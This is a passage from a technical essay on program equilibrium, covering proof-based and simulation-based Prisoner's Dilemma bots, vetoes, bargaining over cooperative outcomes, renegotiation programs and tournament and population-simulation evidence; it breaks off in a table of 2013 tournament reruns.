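Suppose a programmer wants both DUPOC's openness and PrudentBot's extra point, and accepts an opponent if it passes either program's test. Let P be the condition that a proof shows the opponent cooperating, and V the condition that a proof shows it defecting against DefectBot. DUPOC's test is P, and PrudentBot's is "P and V". The combination is

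> P or (P and V),

which is equivalent to P. The combined program makes DUPOC's moves and gets 3 against CooperateBot. PrudentBot differs from DUPOC only in the opponents it rejects, and a disjunction ignores rejections. To keep PrudentBot's advantage, the program must let a failure of V force defection even when P holds, which makes V a veto.

A veto can't make a program exploitable, because it only turns cooperation into defection. When it overrules a sound test, it raises the program's payoff from 3 to 4, because passing that test guarantees that the opponent cooperates. The veto lowers the payoff in other matches, where the opponent would have cooperated with a program that had no veto but can't verify that this one will cooperate. The opponent then defects, and no test passes.

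### Where to put the veto

The following program puts the copy test first and PrudentBot's veto second:

```
CopyThenVeto(opponent):
    if opponent's text == CopyThenVeto's text: cooperate
    if PA+1 does not prove "opponent defects against DefectBot": defect
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with CopyThenVeto": cooperate
    else: defect
```

The table shows the program's own payoff under this order and two others, assuming that all searches use the same length limit and proof system, as in the bounded PrudentBot of Duclaux and colleagues.

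| Order | Against CooperateBot | Against its exact copy | Against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy test and proof test, then veto | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Veto, then copy test and proof test | 4 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 |
| Copy test, then veto, then proof test | 4 | 3 | 1 or 3 |

If the veto comes last, it has no effect. The program cooperates with an opponent that passes an earlier test without ever checking the veto, and it would defect against every other opponent anyway.

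If the veto comes first, it applies even to exact copies. Two copies then cooperate only if each can prove that the other defects against DefectBot, and that proof may be too long. A program loses nothing by exempting exact copies, because a copy makes the same move it does and neither can get the payoff of 4. The copy test should therefore come before the veto.

No test that CooperateBot can pass should be placed above the veto. M's simulation test accepts every deterministic cooperator it can run in time, so placing it there would leave the veto with almost nothing to reject.

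### Why PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system

PrudentBot defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. A seemingly milder veto is to defect only after finding a proof that the opponent *cooperates* with DefectBot. Without a limit on proof length, a program with this veto can't get cooperation from any opponent that relies on proofs in PA. The program cooperates only if its veto search finds nothing, and PA can't prove that any such search finds nothing. PA therefore can't prove that the program cooperates with anybody, so DUPOC defects against it.

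PrudentBot's own rule avoids this because it depends on a proof that exists. The argument for PrudentBot and DUPOC goes as follows:

1. PA+1 proves that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, because its extra axiom, the consistency of PA, rules out a proof that DefectBot cooperates.
2. PA can check this PA+1 proof line by line without accepting the extra axiom. So PA proves that PrudentBot's search in PA+1 succeeds.
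3. Given this, PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that DUPOC cooperates with it. DUPOC cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does.
4. By Löb's theorem, both cooperate, just as two DUPOCs do.

Two PrudentBots cooperate too, because PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, that proof would fail. Barasz and colleagues note that this variant does not cooperate with a copy of itself.

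They also point out that using a much stronger system than PA+1 for the veto would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no risk. For example, PrudentBot defects against the DUPOC variant that looks for a proof that a proof exists. The two would cooperate if the veto used PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

### The threshold for random opponents

The relaxed PrudentBot, PB_θ, accepts εGFB if θ is at most 1 − ε, the probability that εGFB defects against DefectBot. One proposition in Oesterheld's note lists the boundary case θ = 1 − ε under defection, but the proposition's proof and the main theorem list it under cooperation. Cooperation also follows from PB_θ's code.

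The proof only needs to count cases. With ε = 1/8, εGFB's first three random bits have eight possible values, and it defects against DefectBot for seven of them, so it defects with probability 7/8. If θ is above 7/8, the statement PB_θ needs to prove is false, so PB_θ always defects, and εGFB cooperates with it only one time in eight. The outcome changes abruptly when θ passes 7/8, and PB_θ's programmer has to choose θ without knowing which ε an opponent will use.

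### Proving that a search will fail

When proof length is limited, PrudentBot's proofs also have to fit its budget. The bounded PrudentBot of Duclaux and colleagues uses one proof system, S, for both searches. Against a DUPOC with the same budget of k characters, it needs a proof of at most k characters that DUPOC's search fails against DefectBot.

Checking every candidate would take far more than k characters, and a shorter proof would have to deal with the consistency of S. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n characters ends in a contradiction.

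1. Anything follows from a contradiction. If S had a contradiction with a proof slightly shorter than k characters, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of at most k characters that DefectBot cooperates.
2. DUPOC's search against DefectBot would then succeed. So if the search fails, there is no such contradiction.
3. A proof that the search fails therefore becomes, with a few more lines, a proof of Con(n) for an n slightly below k.

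More precisely, if the proof fits into k characters, S proves Con(k − O(log k)) in k + O(log² k) characters. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether S has a proof of Con(n) that is only about n characters long. They call this the bounded consistency problem, and as far as they know, it is open. They cite Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound of n^c characters for some constant c > 0. If c is less than 1, this bound is far below n and doesn't rule out a proof that fits.

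The table shows what DUPOC and the bounded PrudentBot get in each case. The outcomes are those Duclaux and colleagues report, converted into the payoffs used here. All programs that search for proofs have the same large budget.

| Opponent | DUPOC gets, proofs too long | DUPOC gets, proofs fit | PrudentBot gets, proofs too long | PrudentBot gets, proofs fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
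| DBot | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| CupodTrollBot | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| DupocTrollBot | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| TitForTatBot | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DUPOC | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| CIMCIC | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| EBot | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If the proofs are too long, the veto stops PrudentBot from cooperating with DUPOC, CIMCIC and its own copies, which are the opponents it was designed to cooperate with. PrudentBot and TitForTatBot fail to cooperate whatever the length of the proofs. TitForTatBot simulates PrudentBot against CooperateBot and defects because PrudentBot defects in that simulation.

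The same problem arises without a veto whenever one program's move depends on another's search failing. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when CUPOD plays CIMCIC. Duclaux and colleagues reduce the match to two questions about whether a proof fits within the search limit, each at least as hard as the bounded consistency problem. Depending on the answers, both programs cooperate, both defect, or only CUPOD cooperates.

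### A bounded PrudentBot with two proof systems

Every search in Duclaux and colleagues' setup uses S, so, as they write, a program with a proof budget has no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. A programmer could instead keep the original PrudentBot's two systems and limit the length of both searches, using S for the proof test and S plus the axiom that S is consistent for the veto.

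In the stronger system, the extra axiom implies for every k at once that DUPOC's search against DefectBot fails. The proof's length is a constant plus the characters needed to write k, so it easily fits into a large budget. S can show just as briefly that this proof exists, without proving that S is consistent. The four steps for the unlimited PrudentBot then work with the bounded version of Löb's theorem. With a large enough budget, this PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copies, however the bounded consistency problem is resolved. It is as safe as before because it still cooperates only after S has proved that the opponent cooperates.

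### Vetoes that use simulation

A programmer might try to avoid these proofs by running the opponent against DefectBot and defecting if it cooperates. This works well for CooperateBot, but an opponent that searches for proofs causes the same difficulty as before. Suppose M gets such a veto, placed after its copy test, and meets DUPOC:

1. M runs DUPOC against DefectBot. DUPOC's search fails, it defects, and the veto doesn't apply.
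2. DUPOC cooperates with M only if it can prove that M cooperates. M's move depends on the simulation in the first step, so DUPOC has to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails.
3. That proof has to fit into the budget of the search it describes. This is the bounded consistency problem again.

If the proof is too long, DUPOC defects, M's remaining tests fail, and each player gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got without the veto. DBot runs the same simulation and causes the same problem for DUPOC. A larger budget for DUPOC doesn't obviously help, since it also lengthens the search that DUPOC has to prove will fail.

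Giving M a stronger proof system wouldn't help either. PrudentBot's veto depends on whether a proof exists in a system that PrudentBot's programmer chose, and DUPOC can confirm this in its own weaker system. But the simulated veto depends on what DUPOC actually does, which DUPOC has to prove in its own system.

A short step limit solves the problem if M treats a timeout as no verdict. Suppose M runs the opponent against DefectBot for a million steps and defects only if the opponent has cooperated by then. CooperateBot cooperates immediately, so M defects and gets 4. A DUPOC with a large budget is still searching when the limit is reached, so M continues to its next test. DUPOC can prove that M's test will time out by tracing the first million steps of its own search. The proof may be long, but its length depends mainly on M's step limit, so a large enough DUPOC budget can accommodate it.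 M and DUPOC then cooperate by the usual argument from Löb's theorem. If M treated the timeout as a rejection, it would defect against every DUPOC with a long search.

Because of the step limit, the veto doesn't apply to an unconditional cooperator that waits a million steps before cooperating, so M gets 3 from it instead of 4.

Random opponents need more care. εGFB cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so a veto based on a single run rejects εGFB with that probability. This sounds negligible for ε = 0.01, but it cuts M's cooperation in half. M can no longer prove that εGFB always cooperates, since εGFB copies M and M sometimes defects. The two programs then simulate each other until either εGFB stops the chain by cooperating or M's veto stops it with a defection. Both have a 1% chance at each level. If m is the probability that M cooperates,

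> m = (1 − ε)(ε + (1 − ε)m), so m = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 this is about 0.497, and each player averages about 2 instead of 3. If the veto applies only when εGFB cooperates with DefectBot in two independent runs, the chance of a veto at each level falls to 0.01%, and M cooperates about 99% of the time. A proof with a threshold, as in PB_θ, avoids the loss entirely if θ is low enough.

### Rejecting obvious cooperation

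The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes a veto that doesn't involve DefectBot. The program, which a commenter calls EsotericBot, uses a weak and a strong proof system:

```
EsotericBot(opponent):
    if the weak system proves "opponent cooperates with EsotericBot": defect
    if the strong system proves "opponent cooperates with EsotericBot": cooperate
    else: defect
```

CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove, so EsotericBot defects against it and gets 4. EsotericBot can't be exploited if the strong system is sound, and it cooperates with its own copy. If the weak system proved that one copy cooperates, the other would defect and exploit it, which is impossible, so both weak searches fail. If the strong system can prove that they fail, the two copies are in the same position as two DUPOCs and cooperate.

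EsotericBot does worse against DUPOC, which fits Barasz and colleagues' result about modal agents that look only at their own match. A commenter on the post confirms that EsotericBot and DUPOC defect against each other if DUPOC and the weak search both use PA.

According to the post, a DUPOC with a strong enough proof system should do better, but a stronger system doesn't help if the weak system is PA and proof length is unlimited. If DUPOC cooperated, it would have found a proof, and PA could prove that DUPOC cooperates by checking that proof. EsotericBot's weak search would then succeed, and EsotericBot would defect.

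The post also suggests using one proof system with a short limit for the veto and a much longer limit for the proof test. With these limits, EsotericBot and DUPOC can cooperate. For any fixed veto limit, a DUPOC with a large enough budget can prove that the short search fails, if necessary by checking every candidate. That budget could be enormous. A shorter proof may exist, but the programmer can't count on it.

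EsotericBot also punishes opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove. If a program cooperates only with EsotericBot's exact text, EsotericBot finds the short proof that it will cooperate and defects, leaving it with 0. One commenter felt that this went too far in "defecting against people who obviously cooperate".

### When a veto is worth having

The case for a veto is strongest when M is likely to meet many programs that cooperate unconditionally, perhaps because their authors didn't think about the opponent's code. The veto gains M one point against each of these programs, but M loses two points, getting 1 instead of 3, against each opponent that the veto turns from cooperation to defection. It raises M's average score if M meets more than twice as many unconditional cooperators as opponents it turns to defection. If 10% of opponents are unconditional cooperators, the veto must turn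 fewer than 5% to defection. A short simulated veto placed after the copy test should lose the cooperation of few programs that rely on proofs if their budgets are large, but it does lose TitForTatBot's. The effect on other players may also matter, because a population that tolerates unconditional cooperators can become easier for defectors to invade.

M's player has less to gain if opponents expect the veto. Nobody who expects it would submit CooperateBot, which gets 0. They could submit this program instead:

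```
NearlyCooperateBot(opponent):
    if opponent's text == DefectBot's text: defect
    else: cooperate
```

NearlyCooperateBot defects against DefectBot's exact text but cooperates with every other program, including a DefectBot with an added comment. PrudentBot needs only two short proofs to cooperate with it, and both players get 3. If the proofs about its own copy are too long for the bounded PrudentBot, a player facing it gets 3 by using NearlyCooperateBot but only 1 by using PrudentBot, so two PrudentBots are not in equilibrium.

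## When the tests point to different cooperative outcomes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every test that passes leads M to cooperate. If both the copy test and the simulation test pass, it doesn't matter which one M follows, and without a veto, nothing can conflict with that move. Many other games have several ways to cooperate, and the players may prefer different ones. Two tests can then both pass but lead to different moves, so the rule "accept if any test passes" no longer determines what the program does.

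### Why there are so many cooperative outcomes

Tennenholtz's folk theorem describes the payoffs that programs like CwC can sustain. As Cooper and colleagues state it, with some restrictions to avoid programs that run forever, players can reach exactly the payoffs that are feasible (independent moves can produce them) and individually rational (each player gets at least their minimax payoff). A player's minimax payoff is the lowest the others can force on them.

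The proof extends CwC. All players submit the same text, which lists each player's part in the target outcome. If the texts match, each program plays its part. Otherwise, it holds the deviating player to the minimax payoff. Van der Hoek and colleagues compare this to repeated games, in which players can punish a deviation in later rounds. In a one-shot game, a program can instead detect the deviation in the opponent's code and punish it at once.

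The two conditions allow a wide range of outcomes, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On AXRP, Oesterheld described an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 1.8 and the second gets 3.4. The first player accepts this because submitting any other program would trigger defection and earn at most 1. With M, the question of how to divide the gains doesn't arise, because its tests check only for full cooperation, which gives each player 3.

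In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out that games like the Prisoner's Dilemma have one salient cooperative outcome, so people who design their agents separately can easily settle on it. They contrast these games with bargaining problems, which have several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if every outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other.

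### Two schemes and two rankings

Suppose two players can cooperate under scheme X or scheme Y:

| | Player 2 plays X | Player 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays X | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 plays Y | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Each player can guarantee an average of 1.75 by playing their own favourite a quarter of the time. Both (4, 2) and (2, 4) give each player more than this, so the folk theorem allows either.

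Now let each program contain a list of the schemes it accepts, with its favourite first:

```
Ranked(opponent):
    for each scheme on own list, in order:
        if opponent's list contains the scheme: play it
    play the first scheme on own list
```

If player 1's list is X, Y and player 2's is Y, X, both tests pass for both programs. Each program correctly finds that the other accepts the first outcome on its list, so player 1's program plays X, player 2's plays Y, and each player gets 1.

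Both tests can pass because they check what the opponent is willing to play. A sound test for X would pass only if the opponent played X, and a deterministic opponent can't play both schemes. Even with sound tests, though, the programs can fail to coordinate. Suppose player 2's program is player 1's with X and Y swapped throughout, and the tests treat the two labels alike. Swapping both the labels and the players leaves the game unchanged, so if the first program plays one scheme, the second plays the other. This holds whether the programs use lists, proofs or simulations.

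Private randomness helps only a little. If each program tosses its own fair coin, their moves match half the time and each program averages 2, the highest equal payoff possible with independent moves.

A shared ranking avoids the mismatch. If both lists start with X, the players get 4 and 2. A shared fair coin that selects X or Y for both programs gives each player 3 on average. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover this outcome, because independent moves can't produce it. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that conditional commitments, which can include joint lotteries, can sustain all feasible and individually rational payoffs of a two-player game.

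### The cost of accepting both schemes

A player may also submit a program that accepts only one scheme. Suppose that two programs which both accept either scheme toss a shared coin. The payoffs are then:

| | Player 2 accepts either | Player 2 accepts only Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts either | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Player 1 accepts only X | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If player 1 accepts either scheme, player 2's best reply is to accept only Y, which raises player 2's payoff from 3 to 4. This pair is an equilibrium because player 2 gets the highest payoff in the game, and player 1's payoff of 2 is the best possible against a program that always plays Y. The reverse case, in which player 2 accepts either scheme and player 1 accepts only X, is also an equilibrium.

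Two inflexible programs get 1 each and are not in equilibrium, since either player could get 2 by accepting both schemes. Two flexible programs aren't in equilibrium either. The choice of programs is therefore a game of Chicken, in which each player wants to be the inflexible one but both do badly if both are inflexible.

An inflexible program doesn't need to read its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if two moves are in equilibrium in the base game, programs that always play those moves are in program equilibrium. Two programs that always play Y are therefore in equilibrium here, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma the only such pair always defects.

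Stastny and colleagues observed the same trade-off in learning agents. They trained agents separately on a repeated game with payoffs of (4, 1) for one scheme, (2, 2) for the other and 0 for a mismatch. Agents that could switch between two standards of a good outcome failed to coordinate only if their opponent accepted neither. But when the opponent accepted only one standard, these agents followed that one.

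Player 1 can protect the coin toss with a program that follows the coin if the opponent does and otherwise plays X. An opponent that rejects the coin then gets at most 2, by playing X as well. Two programs of this kind, with player 2's falling back on Y, are therefore in equilibrium and earn 3 each. But player 1 gets only 1 against a program that always plays Y, when playing Y too would have earned 2.

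Player 1's program can compromise by giving way with probability r. An opponent that always plays Y then averages 1 + 3r, and player 1 averages 1 + r. The opponent gains nothing by rejecting the coin as long as r is at most 2/3. At r = 2/3, player 1 averages about 1.67 against this opponent.

### Choosing a scheme by a common rule

Each program can read both source codes, so both can use them to compute which outcome to choose. For instance, the player whose source code comes first alphabetically could get their favourite outcome. Both programs would compute the same answer, but the players would then compete to write source code that sorts first.

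A lottery built into the programs is harder to manipulate. Each player includes a bit, 0 or 1, and the programs play X if the bits are equal and Y if they differ. As with combined random seeds, the lottery is fair if at least one player chooses at random. Kalai and colleagues use such jointly controlled lotteries. The players have to choose their bits without seeing each other's, because otherwise the player who submitted second could pick the outcome. A public random draw, like the shared sequences used for simulation, doesn't have this weakness.

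A fair coin is an obvious choice because the game is symmetric. Stastny and colleagues note that every impartial welfare function recommends a fair coin in such games. A welfare function scores an outcome for the players as a group, and it is impartial if swapping the players doesn't change the score.

In the asymmetric game, reasonable principles favour different outcomes. Maximising the total payoff favours (4, 1), which totals 5, over (2, 2), which totals 4. Maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours (2, 2). Maximising the product of the payoffs favours a fair coin flip between the two, which gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, while each outcome on its own gives 4. So two programmers who both want a fair ranking can still write programs that don't match.

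### Renegotiating a mismatch

Another approach is to let the programs disagree first and then improve on the result. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, construct programs that do this. Each one contains a default program, such as "always play X", and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the opponent is a renegotiation program too. If not, it runs its default.
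2. If so, it works out which outcome the two defaults would produce against each other.
3. Each program has a renegotiation function, which maps this outcome to one that is at least as good for both players. If both functions give the same result, the programs play it.
4. Otherwise they play their default moves.

A mismatch can occur even if each player has chosen the best program given their beliefs, because those beliefs may be wrong. Each player may choose a program that always plays that player's favourite outcome, expecting the other to give way.

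Renegotiation seems never to make a player worse off, since it either improves the outcome for both players or leaves the defaults in place. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this under the assumption that opponents don't punish renegotiation, meaning that when no renegotiation takes place, opponents respond to a renegotiation program exactly as they would to its default.

But both functions have to pick the same improvement, which brings back the original problem. Each program therefore proposes a set of all the outcomes it would accept in place of the default, and a selection function picks an efficient outcome from those in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, the defaults stand.

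### What the sets guarantee

Under some assumptions, players lose nothing by choosing sets that guarantee each player at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of these lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the example with X and Y, the efficient outcomes are (4, 2), (2, 4) and lotteries between them, so the Pareto meet minimum is (2, 2).

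For example, suppose a mismatch gives the players (1, 1). Player 1 adds all outcomes that give player 2 exactly 2 and player 1 at least 2. Player 2 adds all outcomes that give player 1 exactly 2 and player 2 at least 2. The only outcome both players add is (2, 2), which the programs can reach with a lottery that makes them match half the time. Each player now gets at least 2 instead of 1.

Player 1 takes little risk by adding these outcomes, because none of them gives player 2 more than the 2 it gets at (4, 2), player 1's favourite. Adding (3, 3) would be riskier, because an opponent that would have accepted (4, 2) could drop (4, 2) from its own set and get 3 instead.

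The sets must also be able to depend on the opponent's program, so that player 1 can include (2, 2) only when it helps. Some opponents might accept (3, 1.8) but not (4, 2). If player 1 always included (2, 2), the selection function might pick it instead of (3, 1.8), giving player 1 one point less.

The result requires several assumptions:

- Players are certain that opponents which don't renegotiate treat a set-proposing program just like its default.
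- They are certain that opponents won't respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing any of their own.
- If adding outcomes doesn't change a player's expected payoff, the player adds them.
- Adding outcomes that both players like at least as much as the current selection never makes the new selection worse for either.
- The players can fine-tune the outcome, for example with shared lotteries.

More rounds of renegotiation don't raise the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may still end up barely above it, even if every round improves the outcome. This happens if each player expects the other to give in almost completely by the last round and therefore offers only tiny concessions.

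The theorem also assumes that the players' beliefs about their opponents stay fixed. Suppose renegotiation replaces the (1, 1) for two inflexible programs in the table with the guaranteed (2, 2). Against a flexible program, an inflexible program earns 4 and a flexible one earns 3. Against an inflexible program, either choice earns 2. Being inflexible is therefore never worse, so both players may well choose it and get 2 each. Without renegotiation, the game also has an equilibrium in which each player picks one of the two programs at random and gets 2.5 on average. A better fallback can therefore leave both players worse off if it makes them less willing to compromise.

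Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid changing these incentives. The players commit to a "token game", in which the moves they announce determine what they do in the real game. Every outcome of the token game is at least as good for both players as the matching original outcome, and each player's payoff v becomes mv + b for some fixed m > 0 and b, so the strategic structure stays the same. In the paper's version of Chicken, which also allows payments between the players, each player loses 2 in a crash instead of 9.

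This method fails for X and Y. Neither (4, 2) nor (2, 4) can be improved for one player without hurting the other, so both outcomes must stay as they are. Player 1's formula must then map 4 to 4 and 2 to 2, which requires m = 1 and b = 0, so a mismatch still gives a payoff of 1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such improvements exist in almost any game whose total payoff varies, but only if the players can also sell an outside party a contract that depends on the token game's result.

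### What the players must agree on beforehand

Each of these rules works only if both programs follow it, so the players need some convention before they write their code.

| Rule | Payoffs if both programs use it | Convention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fixed ranking | 4, 2 or 2, 4 | which scheme comes first |
| Lottery from both source codes | 3 each on average | how to read and combine the bits |
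| Public random draw | 3 each on average | the source and how to read it |
| Set-valued proposals | at least 2 each, under the assumptions above | the program format and the selection function |

A fixed ranking requires the players to first settle the question they disagree about. The copy test has the same drawback, because two players can submit identical texts only if they have already agreed on an outcome.

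The conventions for a lottery are easier to agree on, since in a symmetric game neither player cares which result stands for X. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the selection function causes no bargaining problem either, because if the players prefer different functions, each can adjust their sets so that the outcome is the same under both. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare the choice to agreeing on a programming language. The players must still choose the same function, because two programs with different functions could pick (4, 2) and (2, 4) from the same overlap and mismatch again.

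The programs also have to recognise each other as renegotiation programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a program can check whether the opponent's text follows the right template. This check is less strict than the copy test because the defaults and the sets can differ. However, a program that carries out the same procedure in an unfamiliar format would fail the check, and the opponent would use only its default.

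## Evidence from tournaments and simulated populations

Whether a program benefits from cooperating with many kinds of opponent depends on the mix of opponents, which can change. If players keep switching to whichever program scores highest, a program that is safe in every match may still allow the spread of programs that make the population easier to exploit. Online forum users have argued over whether this is a problem for programs like DUPOC.

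### Do tolerant programs invite defectors?

The critics start from a population of DUPOCs. A player can switch to CooperateBot without losing points, since both programs score 3 against everybody, so CooperateBots can accumulate by chance. Once there are enough of them, DefectBot scores higher than any other program, and the population may end up in mutual defection. The critics don't think PrudentBot solves this. It defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with DUPOC, so DUPOCs can accumulate first and CooperateBots after them.

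Such drift can't happen in a population of CwC, because any other program scores at most 1 against CwC instead of 3. A player who switches away from CwC with probability δ therefore loses at least 2δ on average. The critics conclude that populations of CwC are stable, unlike populations of DUPOC.

M has the same weakness as DUPOC, because it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

CwC's stability also keeps improved versions from replacing it. CwC defects against a copy with a changed comment just as it does against DefectBot. If a share x of the population uses one version and the rest use another, the two versions earn 1 + 2x and 1 + 2(1 − x), so the more common version drives out the other. The same formula applies to a population of CwCs and DUPOCs, which defect against each other, so neither can spread in a population made up mostly of the other.

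A population can also escape mutual defection. If a share x of a population of DefectBots switches to DUPOC, the DUPOCs earn 1 + 2x while the DefectBots still earn 1, so DUPOC can spread from any starting share.

The critics' case gets stronger if analysing an opponent reduces a program's payoff. Suppose DUPOC loses a small amount e per match, and PrudentBot loses 2e because its reasoning has two levels. CooperateBot then earns more than DUPOC in a population of DUPOCs, so it spreads by selection and not just by chance. DUPOC can also no longer spread among DefectBots unless its share is above e/2.

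Cooperation can survive even so. Take a population with a share c of CooperateBots and a share p of PrudentBots, where everyone else uses DUPOC. The average payoffs are:

> CooperateBot: 3 − 3p
>
> DUPOC: 3 − e
>
> PrudentBot: 3 + c − 2e

The three programs earn the same payoff if c = e and p = e/3. For e = 0.03, that means a population of 3% CooperateBots, 1% PrudentBots and 96% DUPOCs, all earning 2.97, while a DefectBot would earn 1.09. PrudentBots earn enough from exploiting CooperateBots to cover their higher costs, and they keep CooperateBots rare. In one forum user's simulations, which used slightly different payoffs, populations cycled instead of settling at this mixture, and DUPOCs made up almost the whole population most of the time. When the cost was small, DefectBots stayed rare from nearly all starting points.

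M's copy test helps here if the penalty depends on how long a program runs. Two copies of M only compare their source code before cooperating, so a player in a population of Ms would barely reduce its penalty by switching to CooperateBot.

### Eight programs in a simulated population

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to simulate which programs take over a population. In this model, programs meet at random, and a program's share grows whenever it earns more than the population average. Their main library consists of CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and OBot, which cooperates only with CooperateBot. The library doesn't include M, and it also lacks CwC, so the simulations can't directly compare the two sides of the forum dispute.

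A player gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. Each payoff is one point lower than in the table used so far. This does not change which programs spread.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in this game, but every population the researchers simulated from random starting shares ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived alone in some of them and alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in most. These three programs cooperate with each other, so each earns 2 whatever its share of the population.

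The critics were therefore right that CooperateBots can persist among DUPOCs. Whether DefectBots can then spread depends on the shares. Suppose DUPOC has a share p and all other players use CooperateBot. A newly arrived DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each DUPOC, while everyone else earns 2. It has no advantage if

> 3(1 − p) ≤ 2, which means p ≥ 1/3.

So this mixture resists DefectBots only if DUPOC makes up at least a third of it.

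DUPOC's share can be smaller if TitForTatBots are present, because they also defect against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues find that DUPOC has a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium of the library, and that no other program appears in all of them. The figure follows from two conditions:

- DefectBot has no advantage only if CooperateBots make up at most 2/3 of the population.
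- OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DUPOC. It has no advantage only if TitForTatBots are at most twice as common as DUPOCs.

If CooperateBots make up the full 2/3, DUPOC needs at least a third of the remaining third, which is 1/9.

Replicator dynamics contain no mutation or random drift, so these simulations don't test whether CooperateBots would slowly accumulate past the limit. If they did, DefectBots could spread at first. In a population of 10% DUPOCs, 85% CooperateBots and 5% DefectBots, for example, DefectBots earn 2.55, DUPOCs 1.90 and CooperateBots 1.85. As DefectBots spread, CooperateBots become less common relative to DUPOCs. Once CooperateBots are less than twice as common as DUPOCs, DUPOCs earn more than DefectBots and cooperation recovers. In a finite population, though, the last DUPOCs might disappear by chance before that happens.

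The library also has a partly cooperative equilibrium, in which players use CooperateBot, OBot and EBot with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches, and each averages a payoff of 1.5. None of the simulated populations ended at this equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other libraries. In two of them, all populations again reached full cooperation, and in the third, which had ten programs, 97.5% did. They kept the libraries small because adding a strictly dominated program, one that always earns less than some alternative, doesn't change the equilibria. But this doesn't justify leaving out M, which isn't strictly dominated because two Ms get 2 each and no program can get more than 2 against M. The results show that cooperation can take over among these programs, but they don't show how likely that is among programs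 in general.

### What M would change

M makes the same moves as DUPOC against most of the eight programs, assuming its simulations finish in time and OBot treats it like DUPOC. The clear difference is that M always cooperates with DBot and EBot, while DUPOC exploits them if the proofs it needs are too long.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran their simulations assuming that these proofs do fit. DUPOC then makes the same moves as M against every program in the library, except perhaps CUPOD. Under this assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation, down from 100%. This is the closest published evidence on how M would do, and it suggests that cooperating with DBot and EBot makes full cooperation slightly less likely.

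Because M cooperates with DBot, DBot can spread in a mixture of Ms and CooperateBots, where everyone earns 2. A new DBot gets 2 from each M and 3 from each CooperateBot, so it earns more than 2 however few CooperateBots there are. If DUPOC replaces M and its proofs don't fit, DBot gets −1 from each DUPOC and can spread only if more than three quarters of the population are CooperateBots.

M recovers because DBots defect against each other. They spread until they displace the CooperateBots, then earn less than M and decline too. EBots also exploit CooperateBots, but they cooperate with each other and with M, so they can stay. TitForTatBot can then spread by exploiting EBots. None of these programs can exploit M, but M helps them exploit others by cooperating with them.

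### Programs that know less about each other

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated their variant of the game in which each program receives probabilities for its opponent's identity instead of the opponent's code. A program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

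Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a required probability of 80%, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, while at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. With a required probability of 50%, the threshold was 0.07 when the information was based on similarity of code and 0.14 when it was based on similarity of behavior. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

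So cooperation among these programs doesn't always require perfect knowledge of the opponent, although a program that settles for less can be exploited.

### The 2013 tournament

Entrants in the 2013 LessWrong tournament wrote their programs without knowing what their opponents would submit. Each of the 21 programs played every other program once and had ten seconds to choose its move. The rules banned copying other people's code, and no program played itself, so a copy test could pass only if two people happened to write the same program.

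The three highest-scoring programs in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponent's code and moved at random. Luck played a large part in this result. The winner was set to defect with 80% probability, and it defected against 19 of its 20 opponents. A program with that setting would defect at least 19 times in only about 7% of tournaments. Identical programs also got different scores, with three CooperateBots scoring 24, 26 and 28.

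A commenter reran the tournament 100 times to average out the luck. The table shows some of the results.

| Entry | Strategy | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | cooperates with CooperateBot, otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.08 |
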